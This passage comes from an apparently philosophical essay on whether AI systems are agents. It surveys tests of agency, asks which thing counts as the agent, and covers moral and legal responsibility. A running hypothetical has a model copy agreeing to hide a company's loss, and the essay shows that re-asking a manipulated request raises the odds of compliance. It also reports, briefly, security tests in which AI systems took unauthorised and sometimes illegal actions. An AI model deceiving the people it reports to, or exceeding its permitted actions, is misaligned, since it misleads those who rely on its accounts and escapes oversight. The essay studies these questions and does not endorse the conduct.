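In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned around and went to a different one. The device models predicted this better than an agent model with a single fixed goal, but an agent model that allowed occasional changes of goal did far better than all of them. People also change their goals, so a test that ruled out such changes would wrongly conclude that the accountant is not an agent.

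For 100 random moves, the method gave a 0.92 probability that the system was a device, although both kinds of model predicted the moves badly. The method only compares the models that researchers give it, so it will favor one kind even when both are poor.

Orseau and colleagues regard the thermostat as a borderline case, because describing it as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a device. If the two descriptions also predict its behaviour equally well, someone who started with a probability of 0.5 or 0.1 that it is an agent would have no reason to change it. List's stricter verdict could come from starting out sceptical and demanding strong evidence. For example, someone who started at 0.1 would reach 0.95 only if the agent model predicted the behaviour 171 times as well as the device model.

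Orseau and colleagues see a stronger case for agency in the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Describing the network mechanically would take an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is very short.

But a device model can have a goal hidden inside it, because a program that works out which move serves a goal and then makes that move is also a rule from inputs to outputs. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that if every such program counts as a device and is penalised only for its length, the agent model's advantage can never exceed a fixed limit. They consider also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Almost anything might then look like an agent, because the agent models' planning isn't penalised, so they suggest a penalty for agents as well. The size of these penalties is partly up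 to the researcher and can affect whether a system counts as an agent.

### Changing what an action does

A system can behave exactly as an agent would by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and objects that Orseau and colleagues' method might mistake such a rock for an agent because it uses only the system's actual behaviour. It probably wouldn't in this case, since "the rock stays where it is" is a very good device model. The paper's other objection is more serious. When a system only chooses between two options, such as whether to refuse a single request, its behaviour is already so simple that a goal can't make the description any shorter.

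Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe fails this test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit passes, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

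0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is usually on the left. Once the mouse has had enough trials to discover this, it should choose left.

The experimenter could instead leave the cheese on the right and change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Choosing left would then give it a 0.70 chance of reaching the cheese. A mouse that chooses a direction based on where it is likely to end up would learn to choose left, while one that just turns towards the smell of cheese would keep choosing right, even though it would adapt if the cheese moved.

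The method can also help to identify what an agent wants for its own sake. The researcher cuts one result off from everything it leads to, then checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in how that result comes about. The mouse cares which square it ends up in only because of the cheese, so if its position no longer affected whether it got any, it would stop adapting to changes in the ice. If the accountant still worked to get the figures right in a report that nobody, including the bank, would ever read, she would seem to value accuracy itself and not just what it does for the bank.

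The answer depends on which variables the researcher includes. If she leaves out the bank's losses, the report's accuracy may look like the accountant's final goal when it is only a means. Kenton and colleagues say that the level of detail can also affect whether their method finds an agent. When they analysed an actor-critic system in detail, they found two agents with different goals, the actor and the critic, but in a coarser analysis they found only one.

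A researcher could test a language model by giving it two buttons, labelled "disclose" and "omit", and telling it that a fault has swapped their effects. A model that is trying to inform the bank of the loss should press "omit", while a model that has only learned to associate the word "disclose" with good behaviour would press "disclose" and hide the loss.

A thermostat fails the test because it would still turn on the heater in a cold room even if an engineer had altered the heater to cool the room. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the alteration, they would have designed it differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but they generally don't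 count the finished policy, since it no longer changes.

A language model's parameters are also fixed after training, yet it might still press the other button when it reads about the fault. Whether its policy has changed depends on what we count as its policy. Its complete rule for mapping prompts to answers is the same as before, but its way of using the buttons has changed. The same question applies to the accountant, since she may always have had the rule "press whichever button informs the bank". Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually adapt if told about the change, and it seems fair to let a language model adapt in the same way.

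The test can also reveal that a system is influencing something its designers thought it would leave alone. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, had earlier proposed with other colleagues a recommendation system rewarded for clicks *predicted* by a model of the user. This was supposed to remove any incentive to change the user's opinions. *Discovering Agents* points out that developers usually build such models from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people's opinions had shifted differently in response to what they saw, the records would have been different, and so would the system's recommendations. By the paper's test, the system is therefore influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

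*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method because its verdict on essentially the same causal model can change depending on whether the researcher also represents the rules behind each variable as variables. It instead proposes a continuous measure based on how accurately the assumption that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. This partly returns to Orseau and colleagues' approach and fits Dennett's idea that agency comes in degrees.

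### Learning from later results

Some philosophers think that whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour that a system has learned to produce in response to an internal sign of something in its surroundings. If a bird tries red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to peck at them on sight, its pecking is an action. A thermostat doesn't perform an action when it turns on the heating, because it never learned to do so.

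Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that Dretske's conditions count too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It meets the conditions because it learned to answer "panda" in response to an internal pattern that goes with pictures of pandas. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It has a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

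Butlin traces the difference to the kind of training. AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct answer to each input and adjusts the network towards it. The network's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action affects the situation the system faces next, and the reward doesn't indicate which action would have been correct. To do well, the system has to learn to take some actions for what they make possible later, as when the accountant's refusal led to a clean audit.

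He concludes that a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to select some of its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their usefulness as means. He therefore excludes a program that looks many moves ahead using a model its programmers supplied, because it selects means to an end but didn't learn to do so. He also generally excludes systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best. These systems learn from reward, but pulling one lever doesn't change the situation in which they make the next choice.

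A language model that has only been pre-trained isn't an agent on this account either. During pre-training, its prediction of one word doesn't affect which text it sees next. When people later use it to write a long passage, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it never learned to choose words for their effect on later input.

Butlin mentions that developers train language models by reinforcement learning, but he doesn't say whether this makes them agents. The answer may depend on what counts as one output. If each token is an output, the model can learn to write an early line of reasoning because it helps with a later one, which looks like choosing a means to an end. If the whole answer is one output, and each training episode ends with it, the model is more like the system that plays slot machines. The case for agency is much clearer for a model trained on long tasks,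 where opening the ledger at one step determines what the model can read at the next.

Because Butlin emphasizes a system's history, he says that a network trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does would not be an agent, even if it behaved exactly like the original. The case is realistic, because developers often train small language models on the answers of larger ones. If a small model had learned in this way to keep a report accurate despite every obstacle, it would be strange to decide whether the model had a goal by which training method its developers had used.

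As Butlin could reply, we need the history to explain why the copy's outputs are useful. But part of the explanation is that the original learned to choose those outputs for their results, and the copy may have acquired the same internal way of choosing. Researchers could test whether it did by changing the results of the copy's actions.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) distinguishes this minimal agency from acting for reasons. He argues that a reinforcement learner can act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search forward through the results of its actions. Suppose such a system predicts that hiding the loss will bring a reward of 2 today and −10 when the bank finds out, while reporting it will bring −1 today and 4 after the audit. It would hide the loss if it looked only one step ahead, but report it if it looked two steps ahead, because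 the totals are −8 for hiding and 3 for reporting. In the second case, the system would have taken into account a fact that counts against hiding the loss, which is that the bank would find out.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Dung thinks acting for reasons requires more than comparing the likely results of actions. A person's brain may compare the likely results of different muscle movements without her knowing, and we would not say that she had a reason for each movement. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then approve or reject them. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to act for reasons. There should be, since a four-year-old who fetches a chair to reach the biscuits seems to have a reason for moving it, whether or not she can reflect on it.

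### Degrees of agency

Dung doesn't look for one property that separates agents from everything else. He describes systems along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation, even when something disturbs it.
- Autonomy: it can start acting without a prompt and, at higher levels, relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
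- Efficacy: it changes the world without needing somebody else to carry out its decisions.
- Planning: it has learned to take actions for what they make possible later, and can do so over longer or shorter periods.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, so the word here has nothing to do with whether a thought is about something.

Goal-directedness is the most basic of these tests. A robot that moved at random might start by itself and knock things over, but it wouldn't be an agent because its movements would serve no purpose. At this basic level, Dung attributes a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict, understand or control it. A chess program passes this test, but a pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

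One system has more agency than another overall only if it is at least as high on every dimension of agency and higher on at least one. Often neither system meets this condition. A bacterium moves around without a prompt and affects its surroundings directly, while a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning may be better at planning, so it would make little sense to ask which has more agency overall.

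Dung says that language models without tools lack even minimal efficacy, because they only produce text that a person has to act on. Efficacy is the least convincing of his dimensions. A judge who sentences someone to prison also only produces words that other people act on. Dung accepts that a person who can communicate only by moving her eyes is still an agent, but with less agency on this dimension. It seems more natural to say that her agency is intact but she has less power.

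Chai and Railton also treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing the situation and the available behaviours, having goals, forming expectations about the value of each behaviour, choosing between behaviours, planning and monitoring progress, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all of this without outside control. They think these capacities belong together because each makes the others more useful. For instance, a system can't learn from a surprising result unless it expected a different one.

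A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency, since it only gives a fixed response to a signal. A sponge larva has somewhat more. It can't plan and lacks a full nervous system, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but only because the current carried it. Chai and Railton also note that people don't usually regard image classifiers as agents, because they take no action except to give a label.

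Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, focus more on how closely people should supervise a system than on whether it is really an agent. They compare seven widely differing definitions from computer science. A leading textbook from 1995 defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition excludes thermostats because it requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

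One account rates systems on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of their goals, and generality, meaning the range of tasks they can handle. Its examples are AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's driverless cars. For autonomy, it adapts the scale engineers use for cars, which starts with a human driver doing everything. A regulator could then require more checks on a system that decides its own steps than on one that follows a fixed procedure.

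This makes sense for regulation, but generality has little to do with whether something is an agent. Someone who cared only about chess would be as much an agent as anybody else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also don't require a system to have mental states like a person's, so a system could score highly on their account even if Keshet is right that nothing means anything to it.

### Four systems compared

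The table applies these tests to a thermostat, a chess program and two uses of a language model. The chess program searches ahead using rules and a scoring formula that people wrote, and it never learns. The language model has been through pre-training and reinforcement learning. It either answers one question without tools or spends several days preparing a company's annual report with access to its files. Most of the entries for the language model, and some of the others, are inferences from the tests rather than verdicts stated in the original sources.

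| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Model answering one question | Model working for days with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Barely an agent | Agent | Agent, if beliefs and goals predict its answers well | Agent, if they predict its work well |
| List | Not an agent | Not an agent | Unclear | Unclear, but a stronger case |
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Probably an agent | Too little behaviour to tell | Probably an agent, if its varied steps serve the same goals |
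| Kenton and colleagues | Only together with its designers | Only if it can take in new rules | Only if it answers differently when its answer would have different effects | Only if it changes its methods when their effects change |
| Butlin | Not an agent | Not an agent | Doubtful | Agent, if it learned from the results of long tasks |
| Dung | Minimal goal-directedness at most | Minimal goal-directedness | Some goal-directedness, no autonomy or efficacy | Higher on autonomy, efficacy and planning |
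| Chai and Railton | Very few capacities | Several, but no learning | Can represent and choose, with little autonomy | Most capacities, though people set the end goals |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Narrow, with one simple goal | Narrow, with one main goal | General, with little autonomy or efficacy | General, with more autonomy, efficacy and complex goals |

The disagreement over whether a thermostat is an agent is mostly about how much evidence to require, not about what the thermostat does or how it works. Dennett accepts any system that the intentional stance predicts well enough, Orseau and colleagues find that describing the thermostat as an agent works as well as describing it as a device, and List requires the agent description to be clearly better. Kenton and colleagues get a mixed result because they allow the designers' goals to count as part of a larger system.

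The tests differ more sharply on chess programs. Dennett and Dung count a conventional chess program as having goals because this helps people predict its moves. List rejects it because a description without goals seems to him just as good, and Butlin rejects it because it never learned. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, would pass Butlin's test for minimal agency, and it might also act for reasons in his sense because it searches ahead. A conventional program that played equally well would still fail Butlin's test. List would have reason to treat the two differently only if their histories made one of them easier to explain without goals.

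Kenton and colleagues' test separates chess programs differently, by whether they would adapt to a change in the rules. Suppose a tournament counted stalemate as a win for the player who forces it, instead of a draw. A program with the old rules built in would still avoid stalemate when it was ahead, but one that read the rules from a file before each game would start aiming for it, even if the two had played identically until then.

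Whether a language model answering a single question counts as an agent depends largely on which goal we attribute to it. Dung says that the best way to predict a large pre-trained model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But "it produces likely continuations" is about as simple and makes the same predictions, so attributing this goal seems no more useful than saying the thermostat wants a warm room. A goal such as keeping the bank informed could explain more, such as why the model refuses some requests to leave out a loss but agrees to others that use nearly the same words. One answer can't show that the model has such a goal. Researchers would need its answers to many versions of the request, and its preferences would have to be stable enough for the goal to predict those answers.

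The tests agree most closely about the model that works for days, although it would still fail the biological conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. During a long task, the model can run into many obstacles, such as a missing ledger or a bank website that is down, and find ways around them. A device model would need a separate rule for each obstacle, while "it is trying to get the loss into the report" explains the response to all of them.

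Working on a task for a long time doesn't by itself make a system an agent. A program could spend a week copying figures from one file to another by a fixed procedure, and we could explain this without mentioning goals. Kenton and colleagues' test would help distinguish such a program from an agent. If the company changed its software so that saving a file no longer sent it to the bank, a model that was trying to inform the bank should notice and find another way to send the report, whereas a program following a fixed procedure would save the file and stop. Even if the model passed, List's condition of causal control would also require that its goals made the difference to what it did.

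Kenton and colleagues generally deny that a trained system is an agent once it stops learning, because only its training process would have adapted. Butlin says that it remains an agent, because its outputs still result from learning that was sensitive to what they achieved. Both trace its apparent goals to training, so they differ mainly over whether the finished system keeps them. If it can still detect that an action no longer has the usual effect and choose another, it has kept at least part of what made the training process goal-directed.

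## Which thing is the agent, and what it could answer for

To test whether something is an agent, we have to know which thing we are testing. This is obvious for a person but not for an AI model. Suppose the manager opens two conversations with the same model and asks it in each to leave out the loss. Because the model picks words partly at random, the manager could get a refusal in one and agreement in the other. If the accountant gave both answers, we would say she had changed her mind or had no firm view. But neither conversation had access to the other, so it is unclear whether one agent contradicted itself or two agents disagreed.

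The question "Is this AI an agent?" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies what "this AI" refers to. It could be the computer, the trained network, a single conversation, the character the network presents, the network with its tools and memory, or the people and machine together.

### The computer and the network

In List's view, free will belongs to the whole AI system, not to the computer that implements it. He thinks it would be odd to say that a smartphone acquired free will by running an app. Similarly, the accountant chooses, not her brain, although she couldn't choose without it.

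The way companies run their models is another reason not to look for values in the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip works on many conversations at once. The chip that produced the refusal may have been writing a poem for another user at the same time. It will also behave quite differently if the company loads another network onto it.

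The network is a better candidate for the agent. Its parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next, and any lasting preference for honest accounts depends on them. But Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers objects that a network in this sense is an abstract function, which need not run anywhere and doesn't change during a conversation. When it does run, its behaviour varies greatly with the context.

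If the network has a 0.73 chance of refusing this request, refusing and complying both come from the same tendency, and neither shows that the tendency has changed. We can describe the network as mostly honest, much as we might describe a recipe as too salty, but the network doesn't refuse anything until some software runs it.

### The conversation

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that users talk to something tied to a particular conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief, whether or not it really does. Congdon, in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), quotes him as admitting that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. So Chalmers's paper doesn't show that anything is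 an agent in a stronger sense, but it offers an account of which thing would be one.

One option is the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, compares this to a website's shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though no single machine has to hold it. But a company may switch a conversation from a fast model to a slower one that reasons at length, so Chalmers prefers the "thread", a series of instances in which each receives the conversation's history from the one before. On his view, the manager talked to two quasi-agents, neither of which was inconsistent.

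Congdon points out that a thread could alternate between two companies' models at every token, and expects that the text would still make sense. But coherent text is weak evidence of a single agent, since two people can also write a coherent story by taking turns.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists from one step of a conversation to the next, because he thinks the only connections are the transcript and the similarity of the parameters, which are too little to sustain a mind. They reply that the network also stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them later. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these stored results, one for each combination of attention head, layer and earlier token.

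Beckmann and Butlin's example of what the links can carry is more persuasive than the number of links, which proves little. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a pattern for "rabbit" became active before the model began the line, and it guided the words leading up to the rhyme. If the company switched models halfway through the line, the new model would have to build its own states from the text and might end with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model creates a new mind, if there are minds here at all. Moving the same model to another server need not create one, because the model rebuilds almost exactly the same states.

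A conversation can thus hold something like an intention, and the conversation produced this particular refusal. But it may last only two messages, which is hardly long enough to have a standing preference. Any values it shows come mostly from the network and the instructions at the top of the prompt.

### The character

Users usually think they are talking to Claude or ChatGPT, a character with a recognisable manner, rather than to a network or a thread. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that the model is playing a role.

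They compare a language model to a player in twenty questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it while the others guess, but the model only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. The set of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on, and if we replayed the last step, the model might name a different object. The model likewise never commits to one character, but keeps open a range of characters that the conversation narrows. When the manager's request arrives, both an honest clerk and an obliging one may still be possible, and each of the two conversations produces a different one.

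On this account, the refusal belongs to the honest clerk, just as Hamlet's hesitation belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan notes that talking about role play lets people use words like "believes" about a model with some impunity. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he tells Claude that he is having a similar conversation with another instance in another window. Claude describes the two instances as parallel instantiations of the same patterns. Shanahan finds the imagery useful but does not treat it as a report of an inner life.

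Beckmann and Butlin think the role-play account makes characters seem too fleeting, because later training gives one role, the helpful assistant, a special place. They cite Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how far they were from the usual assistant. A long conversation could move a model away from the assistant role, and keeping its activity near the assistant end of this range prevented that.

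Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on the model Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led it to speak as a conscious being. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they altered the stored traces of its earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged, it called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from one model in one conversation, but it suggests that some internal mechanism keeps a character going.

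Evidence also suggests that a model's preferences depend on its character. Gilg and colleagues found an internal pattern that tracks how much a model favours a task. With the usual assistant character, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email. When the model took on an evil character, the same pattern became strong for the fraudulent email. If that result holds up, the question of what the network prefers may have no answer unless a character is specified.

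It seems more natural to say that a character is what an agent is like than that the character is the agent. Two accountants can be honest in exactly the same way and still be two people. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his head. People who knew him said that he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and the standard view is that he remained one person. A model that changes character in mid-conversation also keeps access to everything that came before. Still, Beckmann and Butlin think we are free to reject the more natural description, and they take seriously the idea that one character is one mind, wherever it appears.

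### Adding tools, memory and people

A model that prepares an annual report also needs software to run its tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness. Together, the model and harness can last for years, and they can file the report as well as write it.

If the system could read the same record of past decisions in both conversations, and its second reply still contradicted the first without giving a reason, we could fairly call the system inconsistent. So engineers can make one agent out of what would otherwise be two by giving both a shared record and making them use it.

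Sven Nyholm draws the boundary wider still. In a 2018 passage that List quotes, he argues that we shouldn't regard AI systems as acting on their own. People start, supervise and manage what they do, so the agency lies in a collaboration between people and machine. Here the manager makes the request, the company supplies the standing instructions, and an employee may approve the report before it goes to the bank. List replies that a system which waits for a prompt can still choose once it is working. Both may be right, because a system could make choices in its own part of a task that the whole collaboration performs.

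Nyholm's description is a better fit for the copy that agreed than for the copy that refused, because the second copy worked against the manager's aim. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives users a different role, arguing that characters emerge from the exchange between model and user, as they do between two people playing Dungeons and Dragons, and do not exist inside the model alone. On this view, a manager who coaxes a model into playing an obliging clerk has helped to create the clerk.

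| Candidate | What persists | Where the values are | What it does | What the two replies show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | The chips | Nowhere, apart from the network it runs | Calculates for many conversations at once | Nothing about the computer |
| Network | The parameters, until developers change them | In the parameters, as tendencies | Nothing until software runs it | One tendency with mixed results |
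| Conversation | The text and the states built from it | Mostly borrowed from the network and prompt | Produces this reply | Two agents disagreed |
| Character | A pattern that recurs across conversations | In the pattern | Acts only through a conversation | One character wavered, or two appeared |
| Network with tools and memory | The software and its records | In the parameters, instructions and saved notes | Writes and files the report | One inconsistent agent, if the copies share a memory |
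| People and machine | The organisation and its procedures | In the people, the rules and the network | Requests, writes, approves and sends | The organisation has no reliable way to handle the request |

No single row is right for every purpose, and Beckmann and Butlin cite others who think we can count language models differently in different contexts. The conversation is the best choice for explaining one reply, while the network matters more for deciding whether to buy the product. But we shouldn't combine rows without noticing. For example, someone might call an AI a responsible agent because its values are stable, it sends reports to banks and it apologises for mistakes, when the stability may belong to the network, the sending to the harness and the apology to a conversation that began after the mistake.

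### What responsibility adds

List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. It is necessary because we don't blame people for what they had no choice about or control over, such as harm they cause while sleepwalking. It isn't sufficient because holding something responsible means applying a moral standard to it, which makes sense only if it is capable of moral thought. Attributing free will to it, in his sense, only explains its behaviour as choice. An AI system could choose skilfully between ways of hiding a loss without any understanding of what is wrong with hiding it.

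In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) set out what else a responsible agent needs. It needs control, which they understand as responsiveness to reasons, including moral ones. It must also know what it is doing, whether this is right or wrong, and what is likely to follow. To be blameworthy for a wrong act, it must know of at least one permissible alternative. It needn't have this knowledge consciously in mind, as long as the knowledge is easy to recall and guides what it does. They see no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet these conditions, with one possible exception.

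The exception is knowing that one is the author of the act. Suppose the accountant reads in an audit file that whoever prepared note 7 left out a loss. She knows that this was wrong and harmed the bank, but she has forgotten that she prepared the note. She lacks the thought "*I* did that", which Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller call a first-person representation. Many philosophers assume that such thoughts require consciousness, and if they are right, an unconscious machine can't be responsible for anything. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave this open until there is a better theory of such thoughts.

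When a language model writes "I did this", the "I" has to refer to the thing that acted. Suppose the auditors complain about the copy that hid the loss, and they get the reply "I'm sorry I left it out" in a new conversation. If the agent is the conversation, the one apologising didn't hide the loss, but if the agent is the network, the apology at least comes from the agent that did. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes experiments on whether models can adopt six pictures of what they are, including their weights, a single instance and a character, and whether this affects their behaviour. A model that can adopt any of them on request doesn't yet have a settled view of what it would be answering for.

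### The responsibility gap

Sripada would say that neither the model nor the accountant could be truly responsible, but the bank still needs to know who should repay it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be no good answer for machines that learn. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control how it will behave. If the machine later changes its own rules through learning, nobody can predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame the maker or operator, but we can't blame the machine either. Matthias called this the responsibility gap and thought it would apply to a growing class of machine actions.

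Programmers can lose control over what their systems do. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go and whose programmers don't know which rules it follows. But they add that this doesn't free programmers from all responsibility. Their account of knowledge suggests why. A person can be responsible for a harm if she knows that her act creates a significant risk of harm, even if she doesn't foresee exactly who will suffer it or how.

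A developer can't predict which managers will get a dishonest report. But if the model agrees to hide losses 27% of the time, the developer can discover this by testing, and should expect about 270 dishonest replies to 1,000 such requests. A gap in responsibility remains when a developer tests thoroughly and something still happens that nobody could have foreseen. People already call such cases accidents. The victims may still deserve compensation, and the law can require a company to pay it without proof that anybody was at fault.

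Calling the model an agent wouldn't relieve the people around it of responsibility either. Holding one party responsible doesn't make the others less so. If the manager persuaded a junior clerk to hide the loss, the clerk's guilt would not reduce the manager's. The manager's part is even clearer when he can put the same request to new copies of the model. If each new conversation has a 0.73 chance of ending in refusal, the chance that five in a row do is 0.73⁵, or about 0.21. A manager who asks up to five times therefore has a 79% chance of getting the report he wants, even though the model refuses most such requests.

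### Corporations

The law already deals with agents that aren't human. A corporation can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Fourie describes Peter French's 1979 argument that a corporation can also make decisions, because it has an internal decision structure made up of an organisation chart and rules that turn the acts of individuals into an act of the company. List cites Kendy Hess, who rejects the view that corporations are puppets and thinks they respond to reasons through their own mechanisms.

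Manuel Velasquez objected that a corporation's actions always begin with its members. The corporation may shape their intentions, but they carry out everything it is said to do. H. D. Lewis had objected more broadly shortly after the Second World War, when people were debating the guilt of the German nation. He argued that only individuals act and answer for their acts, so talk of collective action is at most shorthand. Virginia Held took a middle position, arguing that a random crowd can't be morally responsible but a group with a decision-making procedure can.

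A small example shows why the procedure matters. Suppose that a company must disclose a loss if it is both large and certain, and that three directors vote on each point separately:

| | Is the loss large? | Is it certain? | Should we disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

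Under its rule, the company finds that the loss is large and certain, so it discloses the loss, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Philip Pettit emphasize cases like this in their work on group agency. "The company decided to disclose" can't just mean that most of the directors wanted to. Velasquez is still right that people cast the votes and sign the report.

His objection has less force against an AI model, because no person writes its replies. But that also makes the model harder to hold to account. A company fined by a court has money to pay the fine, directors who understand the judgment, and staff who can change its rules. A model has none of these unless people supply them.

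### Legal agency

A corporation can be answerable in law even if it is not a moral agent, and Fourie proposes treating AI similarly. He distinguishes legal agency, which concerns outward dealings between parties, from moral agency, which concerns the agent's inner motives. He also distinguishes it from legal personhood. A legal person can hold rights and duties, while a legal agent can create, change or end them by acting. For example, a newborn baby is a legal person but can't sign a contract.

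Fourie then classifies agents by whether their agency is legal or moral, whether they are individuals or groups, and whether they are human or non-human, which gives eight kinds. He regards a corporation's legal agency as conventional and its moral agency as contested. He regards both as controversial for an individual AI system, and thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the standard for moral agency. His case for considering legal agency for AI systems rests on recent security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions. He says nobody has attributed these actions to any particular agent, whether the companies or the individual developers. Giving the system legal status would add a layer of accountability without replacing the responsibility of developers, owners and users. Lawmakers would still have to decide its duties and rights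 and how to penalise it.

The best-known decisions and statutes on legal status for AI reject it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the "remarkable" suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The UK Supreme Court held in December 2023 that an AI system called DABUS could not be an inventor under British patent law, because only a natural person can be one. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but in 2020 it said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

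The law could still make an AI system a legal person because, as Fourie explains, it can give that status to anything its rules treat as a holder of separate rights and duties. But a legislature would have to specify which thing it meant. If each conversation were a legal person, the copy that hid the loss would be gone, leaving no assets, before the bank noticed. If the network were the legal person, a judgment against it could affect every other customer using it. The most workable choice would be the network with its tools and memory, registered under an owner and insured, and that would look much like the company that runs it, which the bank can already sue.
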